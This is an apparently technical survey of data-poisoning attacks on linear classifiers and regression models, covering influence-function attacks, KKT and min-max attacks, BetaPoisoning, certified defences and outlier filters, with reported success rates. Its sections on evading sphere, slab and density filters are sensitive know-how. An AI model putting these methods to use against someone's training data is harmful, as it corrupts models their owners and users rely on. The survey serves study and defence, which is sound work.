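A training set of only 100 images makes the attack easier. The planted image is 1 per cent of the data, and at least 684 of the 784 directions lie outside the span of the margin points. With C fixed, more training data would not lower the limit on the planted image's effect, but it could add margin points, which would cancel more of each move. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a classifier trained on the full MNIST set, which has tens of thousands of images.

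The attack also relies on the exact training set, but it may still work if the attacker prepares the image against a substitute model. *The Hammer and the Nut* cites Demontis and colleagues (2019), who found that images prepared this way can do great damage if the substitute and target models are similarly complex.

The attacker may find the label harder to control. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from how its users mark their messages. Anyone can send a message, but the sender can't make the users mislabel it. For data other than images, the attacker must also construct a real object, such as an email or a program, with the features the attack requires.

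### Changes too small to see

In Koh and Liang's attack, the attacker keeps a training image's correct label and slightly changes its pixels to flip the prediction on one chosen test image. They used the dog and fish classifier described earlier, which was trained on 1,800 images, each represented by 2,048 features from a fixed image network.

The attack uses the influence function to estimate how each pixel of the training image affects the loss on the test image. It changes the pixels in the direction that raises this loss, retrains the top layer and repeats, for 100 rounds. After every round it restricts the image to values that round to the original 8-bit pixels, so the changes are invisible to a viewer. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them, so the attack as tested requires training data stored at higher precision.

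The clean classifier was right on 591 of 600 test images. Koh and Liang attacked each of those 591 images separately, starting from the clean training data every time.

| Training images altered | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 of 591 (57 per cent) |
| 2 | 77 per cent |
| 10 | 590 of 591 |

These are success rates for 591 separate attacks, so they don't mean that one altered training image made the classifier wrong on 57 per cent of its inputs. Koh and Liang also tried raising the average loss on several test images at once, and found that a single altered training image could flip more than one prediction.

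The influence formula explains why such small changes suffice. Let δ be the change in the training image's features. The estimated change in the weights is

Δw ≈ H⁻¹ (y_i q_i δ − q_i(1 − q_i)(w·δ) x_i),

where q_i is the probability that the model gives to the image's wrong label. The first term shows what happens to the direct effect of δ. The inverse Hessian multiplies it by a large number in directions where the training images hardly vary. If λ = 1 and the losses add a curvature of 99 in one direction and none in another, the same δ moves the weights 100 times as far in the second direction.

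Koh and Liang observed that their attack pushed training images in such low-variance directions. The classifier then overfits the altered image in that direction because no other image provides contrary evidence. This classifier has many such directions, since 1,800 images can't span a 2,048-dimensional feature space. The attack can flip a test image's prediction only if that image also has a component in the chosen direction. Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

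The network also makes the attack easier, because it turned a tiny change in the pixels into a shift in the features about as large as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. A classifier that worked directly on the pixels would receive only the tiny change. Koh and Liang point out that the 2012 attack, which worked on pixels, had to alter its digits in an obvious way.

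The factor q_i makes some training images better targets than others. One image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave that image's label a probability of 77 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent for every other training image. A developer can compute the influence of each training image in advance to see how far a prediction depends on a few of them.

### Replacing training by its optimality conditions

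Both attacks follow a gradient and retrain after each step. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) puts them in a general framework. The attacker has a target model w*, may alter the features of every training point, and minimises the distance between the trained model and w* plus the effort, which measures how much the data have changed. This is a bilevel problem. For convex learners, Mei and Zhu replace training with its KKT conditions, which leaves a single optimisation over both the data and the model.

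Mei and Zhu still use gradients to solve the new problem. They differentiate the KKT conditions, take a step in the data and retrain. For logistic regression, the derivative involves the inverse Hessian, as it does for Koh and Liang. For the support vector machine, they give the derivative of the weights with respect to x_i as α_i y_i. This is only the direct effect and omits the response of the other coefficients, so it overstates how far the weights move whenever the margin points would offset part of the change. Retraining after each step keeps the model correct, but the search may take a poorer route.

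They tested the method on two classifiers. The first was a support vector machine that sorted 1,600 wines into good and bad by 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted it to look as though only alcohol mattered. The second was a logistic regression on 4,601 emails, and the attacker wanted it to ignore the word "credit". Both attacks reached their target model. The wine attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simple method that moved each wine separately to the nearest position that fitted the target. The email attack took 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word everywhere. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word was no longer useful for telling the two apart.

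These reductions of 28 and 41 per cent are relative to the simple methods, and Mei and Zhu report no comparison with the 2012 attack. Their attacker can also rewrite the whole training set, so the results do not show what one planted point could do. Their framework requires data that can change continuously, and they leave label flipping in classification to later work.

If the attacker changes only the labels in least squares, the problem has a closed-form solution, because the weights are linear in the labels. Mei and Zhu use the number of days of ice each year on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, which falls by about 0.1 days a year. An attacker who wants to hide the trend and minimise the sum of squared changes adds 0.1 × (year − 1950) to each figure, so no year changes by more than 5 days. An attacker who minimises the sum of absolute changes instead alters only one figure,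 for either the first or the last year, but must move it by about 170 days, which anyone who plotted the data would notice.

### Doing without the training gradient

For attacks on overall accuracy, *The Hammer and the Nut* argues that an attacker can poison linear classifiers without solving the bilevel problem. Its method, BetaPoisoning, places mislabelled points where the other class is densest. It estimates the density at a candidate point by averaging a bell-shaped function of the distances to sample images of that class, then moves the point by gradient ascent to increase the density. Computing this gradient does not involve training the model, so the attacker never retrains it and needs only a sample from the same source as the training set, not the set itself.

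The method also reduces the number of unknowns by building each planted image as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen images from the attacked class and adjusting only their weights. In the experiments, 15 images were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so the search had 15 unknowns instead of 784 and 30 instead of 3,072.

In the plane, the bilevel problem's best position for a planted point is far from the middle of the wrong class, where the density method puts it. The middle still works because a mislabelled point there is typically an error point with the maximum coefficient C, so its term in the sum of inputs cancels part of what the honest points around it contribute. One such point has little effect, but 100 of them among 400 honest images can cancel a lot.

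The experiments used 400 training images for pairs of digits and 300 for pairs of photographs. Planted images made up to a fifth of the poisoned training set. The density method lowered accuracy about as much as the 2012 attack on support vector machines and a later version of it for logistic regression, and sometimes more when the penalty was weak (C = 100). It was also much faster.

| Attack | Target | Gradient attack | Density method |
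|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | Support vector machine | 123–168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 100 digits | Logistic regression | 261–460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 75 photographs | Support vector machine | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| 75 photographs | Logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 seconds | 7–9 seconds |

The longest gradient attack took almost five hours. The density method ignores the model and can't beat the true optimum of the bilevel problem, so where it did more damage, the gradient attack had probably stopped at a poor local maximum. Part of the difference could also come from the measure, since the gradient attack maximises a loss and the comparison counts errors. The results support the density method for bulk attacks on accuracy, but they don't show that it could replace the gradient attack when the attacker has only one image or wants to flip one particular prediction.

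Poisoned points that cluster near the centre of the wrong class are easy to find. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes four defences that exploit this. One flags a point if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. Another flags a point if it lies too close to the mean of the opposite class. With a fifth of the data poisoned, both found every poisoned image in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests and raised no false alarms. On CIFAR-100, which has more varied photographs, the first missed about 3 per cent of the poisoned images and the second about 2 per cent.

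A third defence, which clusters the points by their distance to that mean, did almost as well. The fourth compares the majority label among a point's nearest neighbours with the majority in a neighbourhood twice as large. It also found nearly all the planted images, but between 38 and 61 per cent of the images it flagged were legitimate.

Gulciftci and Gursoy got the perfect scores by tuning thresholds on the same kind of poisoned data, knowing which images were planted. A real defender would have to guess the thresholds. Gulciftci and Gursoy report that precision falls if the threshold is too high, and both precision and recall fall if it is too low. The nearest-neighbour defence uses the closest 10 per cent of the data set, so it should work less well if an attacker plants fewer points than that, because some of the neighbours would then be genuine. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed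 to evade their defences to future work. An attacker who knew of these defences could spread the planted points out, but this would reduce the damage, and attacks that must pass a filter are harder to optimise.

### A ceiling on the damage to logistic regression

The attacks so far give lower limits on what an attacker could do. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, look for upper limits as well. Their attacker plants a fixed number of points with fixed labels, chooses each feature between 0 and 1, and maximises the logistic loss on the clean training data. As Mei and Zhu do, they replace training by its stationarity condition,

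λw = Σ q_i y_i x_i,

where the sum covers honest and planted points. This is hard for a solver because each q_i is a non-convex function of the margin m_i, and because the unknown inputs of the planted points multiply other unknowns.

To deal with the first difficulty, they treat each q_i as a free number between 0 and 1. Any such number satisfies

log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + q_i log q_i + (1 − q_i) log(1 − q_i) + q_i m_i ≥ 0,

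and the left-hand side is zero only when q_i has its correct value, σ(−m_i). Now add up these expressions over all points. Taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with w gives Σ q_i m_i = λ‖w‖², so the total is a convex function of the unknowns. Requiring the total to be at most zero forces every expression to be zero, and every q_i to be correct. One convex inequality thus does the work of a non-convex equation for each point.

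To handle the second difficulty, they define h_c = q_c x_c for each planted point and use it in place of x_c, which makes the stationarity condition linear. The only non-convex conditions left are q_c m_c = y_c w·h_c, one for each planted point. The new problem is equivalent to the old one. A solver can bound its maximum by dividing the possible values of the unknowns into smaller and smaller ranges and replacing the products with convex approximations in each range.

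Moreira Costa and colleagues used eight data sets of 214 to 4,601 observations and trained on 30 per cent of each, giving training sets of 64 to 1,380 points. They set λ = 2 in the notation used here and added poisoned points numbering 5 to 20 per cent of the training set. To measure the damage, they solved the plain stationarity version with a local solver from five random starting points. This took less than a second on average, except on the spam data.

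With 5 per cent of the training data planted, accuracy fell by 0.26 on the spam data, 0.13 on a set of banknotes and 0.01 on breast cancer biopsies. The largest fall was 0.29, on the banknotes with 20 per cent planted. Accuracy barely changed for a classifier of daily stock market movements, but that classifier was right only 51 per cent of the time before the attack.

The reformulation lowered the ceilings but did not produce stronger attacks. With an hour per run, the best attacks found with the two versions had nearly the same loss where both found one. With the tightest bounds on its variables, the new version found no valid attack in 8 of 32 cases. The experiments include no earlier poisoning attack for comparison. For the banknotes with 5 per cent planted, the best attack found raised the clean training loss to 210. A formula based on the data and the penalty gives a ceiling of 300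 without a solver. The plain version did not lower this ceiling within the hour, but the new version lowered it to 249. Across all cases, the new version reduced the gap between the best attack and the ceiling by a median factor of 1.6 and a maximum of 4.35.

None of the 128 runs closed the gap, so it is still unknown whether any of these attacks is optimal, even with a few dozen training points and three planted ones. The improvement also shrank as the number of planted points grew, because each point adds products of unknowns that the solver can bound only loosely. The upper bounds may be slightly inaccurate because the solver had to keep each q_i a small distance from 0 and 1.

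An upper bound on the loss does not bound the number of errors. On the spam data, the loss that the local attacks reached rose from about 908 to 998 as the share of planted points grew from 5 to 20 per cent, but the fall in test accuracy stayed between 0.26 and 0.27.

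## Removing outliers: worst-case bounds for image and text classifiers

If an attacker can place training points anywhere, the damage has no useful upper limit, because one distant point can reverse a linear classifier. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore study a defender who removes outliers before training. This filter limits where planted points can lie, which makes it possible to bound the harm from any set of them. The bound was low for two image data sets and much higher for text.

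### The sphere and slab filters

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centres of the two classes, meaning their average inputs. The sphere filter keeps a point with label y if it lies close enough to the centre of its own class:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab filter considers only the point's position along the line between the two centres:

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y,

where μ₋y is the centre of the other class. The slab is useful when the sphere is wider than the gap between the classes. A planted point could then pass the sphere filter and still lie well beyond the other class's centre. The defender sets the thresholds r_y and s_y to discard a chosen share of the data. Call the set of points that pass both filters F.

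The sphere limits the length of a planted input, and so limits the distance C‖x_i‖ that one point can move the weights of a support vector machine. Summing this limit over many planted points gives a very loose bound, because it doesn't account for how the clean data counteract them. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the loss instead of the change in the weights.

### From the attacker's problem to a bound

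Suppose the attacker adds a set D_c of k points from F to the clean training data D, and let w* be the trained weights. The clean data's share of the loss can't exceed the whole objective, because the penalty and the planted points' losses are never negative:

Σ over D of loss(w*) ≤ J(w*; D and D_c) = min over w of J(w; D and D_c).

The equality holds because w* is the minimum. The worst case over all attacks is therefore at most

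M = max over D_c in F of min over w of J(w; D and D_c).

This is still a bilevel problem, but the attacker and the learner now compete over the same function. Pick any fixed w. The learner's minimum is no higher than the objective at that w, whatever the attacker plants, so M is at most the largest value that the attacker can give the objective at w. This is the exchange of max and min. With w fixed, the planted points no longer affect one another, and the attacker does best by putting all k of them at the single permitted point with the highest loss. Hence, for every w,

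M ≤ U(w) = J(w; D) + k × max over (x, y) in F of loss(w; x, y).

U is convex in w whatever the shape of F, so the defender can minimise it to get the lowest bound of this kind. Steinhardt and colleagues cap the length of w instead of penalising it, so their formulas have no penalty term, but the argument is the same.

The earlier example had 4,000 clean points, 1,000 each with products y·x of 4, 2, 0.4 and −0.2, and λ = 1,000. Now a filter rejects inputs longer than 4, and the attacker plants 120 points, or 3 per cent. For a positive weight, the worst permitted point has a product of −4 and a loss of 1 + 4w. U is lowest at w = 0.5, where the penalty is 125, the clean losses total 1,900 and the planted losses total 360. The bound is therefore 2,385, or about 0.60 per clean point.

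Planting 120 copies of that worst point attains the bound exactly. The trained weight remains 0.5, because the coefficients of the margin points at 2 increase to compensate, and the clean loss remains 1,900. The attack therefore maximises the total loss without harming the classifier. A bound on the total loss can be well above the real damage when the model does not fit the planted points.

### An algorithm that gives both a bound and an attack

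To minimise U, Steinhardt and colleagues use an online learning algorithm, which updates the model after seeing one point at a time. It starts from w = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current w, and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U(w), and keep it if it is the lowest value so far.
3. Move w a small step downhill on the clean objective plus k times the loss of the point just found.

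For the hinge loss, the first step is to minimise y w·x over the points that pass the filters. This is a quadratic program for each label, and a standard solver can handle it.

After k rounds, the lowest U is an upper bound on M, and the k points form an attack. Training on the clean data plus these points gives a lower bound on M. The two are close for the following reason. Let z_t be the point found in round t and w_t the weights at that moment, and define

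f_t(w) = J(w; D) + k loss(w; z_t).

z_t is chosen so that f_t(w_t) equals U(w_t), so the average of these values over the rounds is at least the minimum of U. For a fixed w, the average of f_t(w) equals the training objective on the poisoned data. The gap between the two bounds is therefore at most the average of f_t(w_t) minus the lowest average that any fixed w achieves. This difference is the average regret in online learning theory, and standard algorithms drive it towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

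The result is a certificate for M, but M bounds the test loss only approximately, because the bound relies on two assumptions. The first is that test loss is close to training loss on the clean data. This is reasonable for a large data set and a well-regularised model, since the possible gap shrinks with the square root of n and grows with the length of w. The second is that removing the clean points the filter rejects hardly changes the model. The analysis assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data, but a real filter discards some of it, and one threshold that Steinhardt and colleagues suggest removes 30 per cent.

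With a fixed filter, the bound holds regardless of when the attacker chooses the points, because M covers every set of k permitted points, including those chosen after watching earlier versions of the model. This assumes that the defender finishes by training to the minimum on all the data. The argument doesn't cover a model that learns from each point once as it arrives, because such a model can depend on the order of the points.

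Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the bound for testing a defence on known data sets at the design stage.

### Images and text under the true centres

In the first experiments, the defender used both filters and knew the true class centres, so the attacker could not influence the filters. Steinhardt and colleagues trained support vector machines on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 and on the 1,800 dog and fish images from Koh and Liang's study. Even with 30 planted points for every 100 clean ones, test error stayed at or below 4 per cent against every attack they tried. The certified limits were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the dogs and fish. (A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average loss also bounds the share of errors.)

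In the digit attack, most of the planted points were at a single location on the edge of F. Except when there were few planted points, the model fitted them almost perfectly and still classified the clean images well. Because the planted points had almost no loss, the bound was close to the actual loss on the clean training data. In the one-feature example, they kept a high loss, so the bound overstated the damage. Gradient ascent, which the 2012 attack used, did less damage and seemed to get stuck at local maxima.

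The film reviews from IMDB were much easier to poison. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised test error from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the filters again used the true centres. Each feature in text data counts a word, so a planted input must consist of whole numbers. The upper bound holds without this restriction, because allowing fractions only gives the attacker more options. The review data were too large for an integer solver, so Steinhardt and colleagues built their actual attack by rounding fractional counts at random. This left a wide gap between the bound and the attack, and the true worst case may be above 23 per cent.

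They attribute the difference to dimension and irrelevant features. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most words are of little use in predicting whether a review is favourable. An irrelevant feature still adds to every honest point's distance from the sphere's centre, so the sphere must be larger to keep the honest points in.

Suppose 10,000 irrelevant features each have a variance of 1, and the class centres are 4 apart. A typical honest point is about 100 from its centre, but only about 1 away in any single feature. An attacker can place a point the full 100 away in one direction. The slab prevents this along the line between the centres, but not in any perpendicular direction. Words also outnumber training reviews by more than three to one, so the honest data don't constrain the classifier in many of those directions.

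### When the attacker can move the centres

Real defenders must estimate the centres from data that may already contain planted points. With two classes of equal size and 30 planted points per 100 clean ones, all given the same label, the planted points make up 30 of every 80 in that class. The estimated centre then moves 37.5 per cent of the way towards their average position. This also rotates the slab, because its direction is the line between the two estimated centres.

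The best attack of this kind needs at most four distinct locations, two in each class. In each class, points at one location have positive hinge loss and affect the classifier directly. Points at the other have zero loss, so they drop out of the weighted sum that makes up the classifier and serve only to shift the filter. Once the points are divided among the four locations, the problem depends only on inner products between seven vectors (the four locations, the two clean centres and w), and a solver can handle it. Steinhardt and colleagues tried many random divisions and kept the most damaging one.

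At 30 per cent poison, error on the digits rose from 1 to 40 per cent, far above the 7 per cent limit certified for the true centres. Error on the dogs and fish rose from 1 to 22 per cent. With 5 per cent poison or less, the digits remained safe, with a worst training loss of 0.12. An attacker could therefore exploit the filters, but only by controlling a large part of the data.

### Getting past other filters

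In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined what an attacker with a more realistic budget of 3 per cent can do against five filters.

| Filter | Removes points with |
|---|---|
| Sphere | A large distance from their class centre |
| Slab | A large distance from their class centre along the line between the centres |
| Loss | A high loss under a model trained on all the data |
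| SVD | A large component outside the main directions of variation |
| Nearest neighbours | A large distance to their fifth-nearest point |

Each filter used the poisoned data to identify the most suspicious 5 per cent of points in each class, then removed them. The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use, so Koh and colleagues judged each attack by the filter that limited it most.

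The attack mainly works by bunching the planted points together. Each point then has close neighbours, so it passes the last filter. A bunch also pulls the data's main directions of variation towards itself, and the model is more likely to fit it than a lone point. The sphere and slab filters are harder to evade this way because 3 per cent of the data can't move a class centre far, so the attack includes these filters as constraints.

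Bunching the planted points together does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a larger set of planted points could, provided that the permitted region for each class is convex. For the hinge loss, this follows from the stationarity condition, which planted points with label +1 enter only through the sum Σ g_i x_i, where each g_i is between 0 and 1. Replacing them all with Σ g_i copies of their average, weighted by the g_i, leaves this sum unchanged. The average lies in the convex region, and its margin is still at most 1. The number of copies may not be a whole number, so a real attack has to round it. A defender who deleted exact duplicates would gain little, since the attacker could add some noise to each copy.

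Koh and colleagues developed three attacks. One of these, the influence attack, follows the gradient of the test loss, as the 2012 attack did, but uses a smoothed hinge loss and returns each point to the permitted region after every step.

The KKT attack avoids the bilevel problem by fixing the model first. The attacker chooses decoy weights w_d with a high test error but a low loss on the clean data, for example by training on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test points. For k₊ planted points at x₊ and k₋ at x₋, all with margins below 1, the stationarity condition becomes

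λw_d + Σ over D of ∇loss(w_d) = k₊x₊ − k₋x₋.

The left-hand side is now a known vector. For given k₊ and k₋, the attacker can solve a convex problem to find the permitted x₊ and x₋ that come closest to satisfying the equation, and can repeat this for several divisions of the budget.

The min-max attack is the 2017 algorithm with the added requirement that planted points have a low loss under decoy weights. The original algorithm selects points with a high loss, which the model may not fit and the loss filter can remove. It raised error on the Enron spam data to only 10 per cent against that filter.

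| Attack | Error on Enron spam (3% without attack) | Error on film reviews (12% without attack) | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack did somewhat better, raising error above 20 per cent, when it refitted the filters as the points moved. It raised error from 1 to 8 per cent on the dogs and fish but had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7, in line with the earlier certificates. The sphere filter was essential, while the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters added almost nothing.

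These attackers knew the test set, the clean training set and the defender's training method. When the defender trained differently, either with a single pass through the data or with the logistic loss, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which now cut the damage considerably. All five filters are automatic. A planted "email" is only a list of word counts, and a person who saw it might notice at once that it isn't a real message.

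Raising the penalty makes C smaller, which lowers the limit on what each planted point can do. But it also restrains the honest points, and a heavily penalised model can't fit both groups. Koh and colleagues varied λ from roughly 37 to 3,700 on the Enron data while keeping the planted points the same. With the sphere filter, test error generally rose with the penalty, though the loss filter caught more planted points at higher penalties. A very weak penalty held test error below 10 per cent under the influence attack, but the min-max attack still raised it to 22 per cent.

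### How many points it takes to produce a given model

The KKT attack tries to reach a chosen model with a fixed budget. One can also ask how large the budget must be. If training on the poisoned data is to produce the target weights w_t, these must do at least as well as any other w on the poisoned objective. The target's disadvantage on the clean data, J(w_t; D) − J(w; D), must be made up by the planted points, each of which can contribute at most the largest possible difference between its losses under the two models. Therefore

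k ≥ [J(w_t; D) − J(w; D)] / max over (x, y) of [loss(w; x, y) − loss(w_t; x, y)]

for every w for which the denominator is positive. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, prove this limit for averaged losses, where the formula has extra terms because the penalty grows with the number of points.

In the one-feature example, take the target to be w_t = 0, where the classifier stops working. For a small positive w, the numerator is 6,200w − 500w² and the denominator is 4w, so the limit approaches 1,550 as w approaches 0. Planting 1,550 points with a product of −4 does bring the weight to exactly 0. So with inputs of length at most 4, an attacker needs 39 planted points per 100 clean ones to do what a single point did without the filter.

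The attack in the same paper adds planted points one at a time. It trains a model on the data so far, finds the point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model, adds that point and repeats. For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, the largest such difference falls towards zero at a rate of about log T/T after T points. Unlike the KKT attack, this one doesn't require the attacker to fix the budget in advance.

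Suya and colleagues tested the attack without any filters. The table shows how many points the attack used to bring a support vector machine close to each target, and the calculated minimum number needed to produce the model it reached.

| Data | Error of target model (approximate) | Points planted | Calculated minimum | Planted per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 13 |
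| Digits 1 and 7 | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 42 |
| Dogs and fish | 10% | 32 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Dogs and fish | 20% | 89 | 45 | 4.9 |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 169 | 83 | 9.4 |

The minimum applies to one particular model, so another model with the same error rate might need fewer points. Still, the contrast between the two data sets is large. In a third test, the attacker tried to make an income classifier label a group of low earners as high earners. For one such group, the attack took 1,866 points against a minimum of 1,667, so it was close to optimal there.

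Against support vector machines, the KKT attack lowered overall accuracy about as well as the new attack with the same number of points. Against logistic regression it mostly failed, because the optimisation problem it solves is no longer convex. With a target error of about 30 per cent on the dogs and fish, the KKT attack left accuracy at 99.5 per cent, while the new attack lowered it to 72.5 per cent.

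### Data that resist poisoning

The digits resisted these attacks even without a filter, which suggests that some data sets are inherently hard to poison. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) look for the properties that make them so. They project the data onto the clean model's weights and measure the distance between the two classes' average scores, the spread of scores within each class, and the size of the permitted region, defined as the difference between the highest and lowest scores a planted input could have.

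The size affects the bound U. For the hinge loss, and without the penalty, U at the clean weights is at most the clean loss plus k times (1 + size). The clean loss is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and a small permitted region limits the second term.

They work out the best attack exactly for a simplified case with one feature, where both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance and permitted inputs run from −u to u. The weight can only be +1 or −1, and the intercept is free. The best attack places mislabelled points at both ends of the range. If u and the budget are large enough, the weight changes sign, and a classifier with 2 per cent error becomes one with 98 per cent error. Otherwise the attack only shifts the boundary, which does little harm if few clean points lie near it.

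They then ran four known attacks on real data, adding 3 per cent poisoned points and using no filter. The table gives the largest increase in a support vector machine's error, along with two ratios: the separation between the classes divided by their spread, and the same separation divided by size.

| Data | Error before attack | Increase (percentage points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
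|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult incomes | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier's error before the attack is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to poisoning. The income classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time, but the attack hardly made it worse. Removing the emails nearest the boundary made the spam filter almost perfect before the attack but did not make it less vulnerable. The two ratios are much better predictors, but this is a correlation over seven data sets, two of which are nearly the same. For the income data, it also depends on calculating the ratios from correctly classified points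 only. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, though they suspect a causal link.

In one of their tests, which used sphere and slab filters to remove outliers, the best attack on Enron raised error from 3.2 to 28.8 per cent, compared with 2.9 to 34.8 per cent without the filters. Filtering increased the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the value for the digits 4 and 9, but the spam classifier remained far more vulnerable than the classifier for those digits. The classes overlapped as much as before, since limits on planted points do not affect that overlap.

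### Searching for the outliers directly

A defender could look for the best set of points to discard instead of scoring points one by one. If the attacker planted z of the n training points, the defender would search for the n − z points that the classifier can separate with the widest gap. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) prove in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and none can always get within a fraction δ of the widest gap in time polynomial in both n and 1/δ.

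The proof covers an even simpler problem, in which the classifier separates the kept points from the origin. It translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into such a data set. Solving the puzzle means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. The data contain two opposite points, e and −e, for every variable, plus one extra pair. No plane can separate both members of a pair from the origin, so the defender must discard one point from each pair, which uses up the whole budget z. These choices correspond to an assignment of true and false. Each clause adds a point that lies safely beyond the plane if the assignment satisfies the clause and narrows the gap if it doesn't, so finding the widest gap would solve the puzzle.

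The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every data set, but not one that is fast on typical data sets. It also requires the classifier to separate every kept point, which the hinge loss does not require. Ding and colleagues argue that the hinge-loss version should be at least as hard, but they don't prove it.

Ding and colleagues turn to DBSCAN, a clustering method that treats points in dense regions as genuine and the rest as outliers. If there are enough clean data to fill their region densely, planted points outside it will be sparse or form small separate clusters. They show that the amount of data needed depends on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than the number of features, so it may not be enormous even with thousands of features. They measure intrinsic dimension by the doubling dimension, the smallest ρ for which 2^ρ balls of half the radius can cover the data inside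 any ball. Points scattered evenly over a flat sheet have a low doubling dimension, however many features describe them. By this account, text is hard to defend more because reviews vary in many independent ways than because the vocabulary is large.

An attacker can evade a density filter by bunching poisoned points together. Three per cent of the Enron data is 124 emails, which would form two very dense clusters if placed at two locations, so the defender must also treat small, isolated clusters as suspicious. If the defender ignores the labels when clustering, the filter will also pass mislabelled points in the middle of the other class, which is where BetaPoisoning puts its points.

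## Poisoned regression data and trimmed fitting

In the classification attacks described so far, the attacker usually fixed each planted label and searched only for an input. In regression the response can be any number in a range, so the attacker can search for the response as well. The defender can discard the points with the largest residuals. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied both attack and defence for least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, which mixes the lasso's L1 penalty with the squared one. Their defence removed almost all the damage in their own tests, but it does much worse against planted points that look ordinary.

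### Choosing inputs and responses together

Take a ridge regression trained on honest and planted points, and let r_c = y_c − w·x_c be the residual of planted point c. If the attacker moves this point by Δx_c and Δy_c, the weights must move so that the gradient of J stays at zero. For small moves this gives

H Δw = r_c Δx_c − (w·Δx_c) x_c + x_c Δy_c.

Let A(w) be the error that the attacker wants to raise, and let s = H⁻¹∇A(w). The gradient of A is then

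- r_c s − (s·x_c) w with respect to the input x_c;
- s·x_c with respect to the response y_c.

Solving one linear system for s gives the gradients for all the planted points at the current weights. The attack starts from copies of training points with altered responses. It moves one point at a time along its gradient, keeps every value within the permitted range and retrains the model after each move.

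For ridge regression with a fixed λ, the most damaging response y_c is always the lowest or the highest permitted value, so an attacker can compare those two values instead of following the gradient. This is because the weights are linear in y_c, which makes the squared error on any fixed set of points a convex function of y_c, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends.

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a much faster attack that needs no gradient. It draws inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data and rounds each feature to the nearer end of its range. It then queries the model and gives each point whichever extreme response is further from the prediction.

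### Damage on three data sets

The experiments used records of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin (167 features after encoding), loans (89 features) and house sales (275 features). Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. They scaled all features and responses to between 0 and 1 and added poisoned points to make up 4 to 20 per cent of the final training set. At 20 per cent, the set had about 117 poisoned points and 467 original ones.

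The table gives the lasso's mean squared test error at 20 per cent for several versions of the attack. The initial response is either 1 − y, where y is the copied point's response, or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. A dash means no figure was reported.

| Initial response | Attack adjusts | Error it maximises | Loans | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Inputs | Training | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Rounded | Inputs | Training | 0.033 | 0.172 |
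| 1 − y | Both | Training | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Rounded | Both | Training | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Both | Validation | – | 0.369 |
| Rounded | Both | Validation | 0.038 | – |

The first row shows an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers. On the house data, rounding the initial response tripled the error, as one would expect if extreme responses do the most harm. An error of 0.369 is worse than predicting 0.5 for every house, which would give at most 0.25. The attack reached the same figure with only 12 per cent of the training data planted.

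Poisoning increased the error proportionally less on the loan data. A linear model fits these data poorly even without an attack, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poisoned points have less effect when the clean points are widely scattered. Across all their experiments, the largest increase in error was by a factor of 156.

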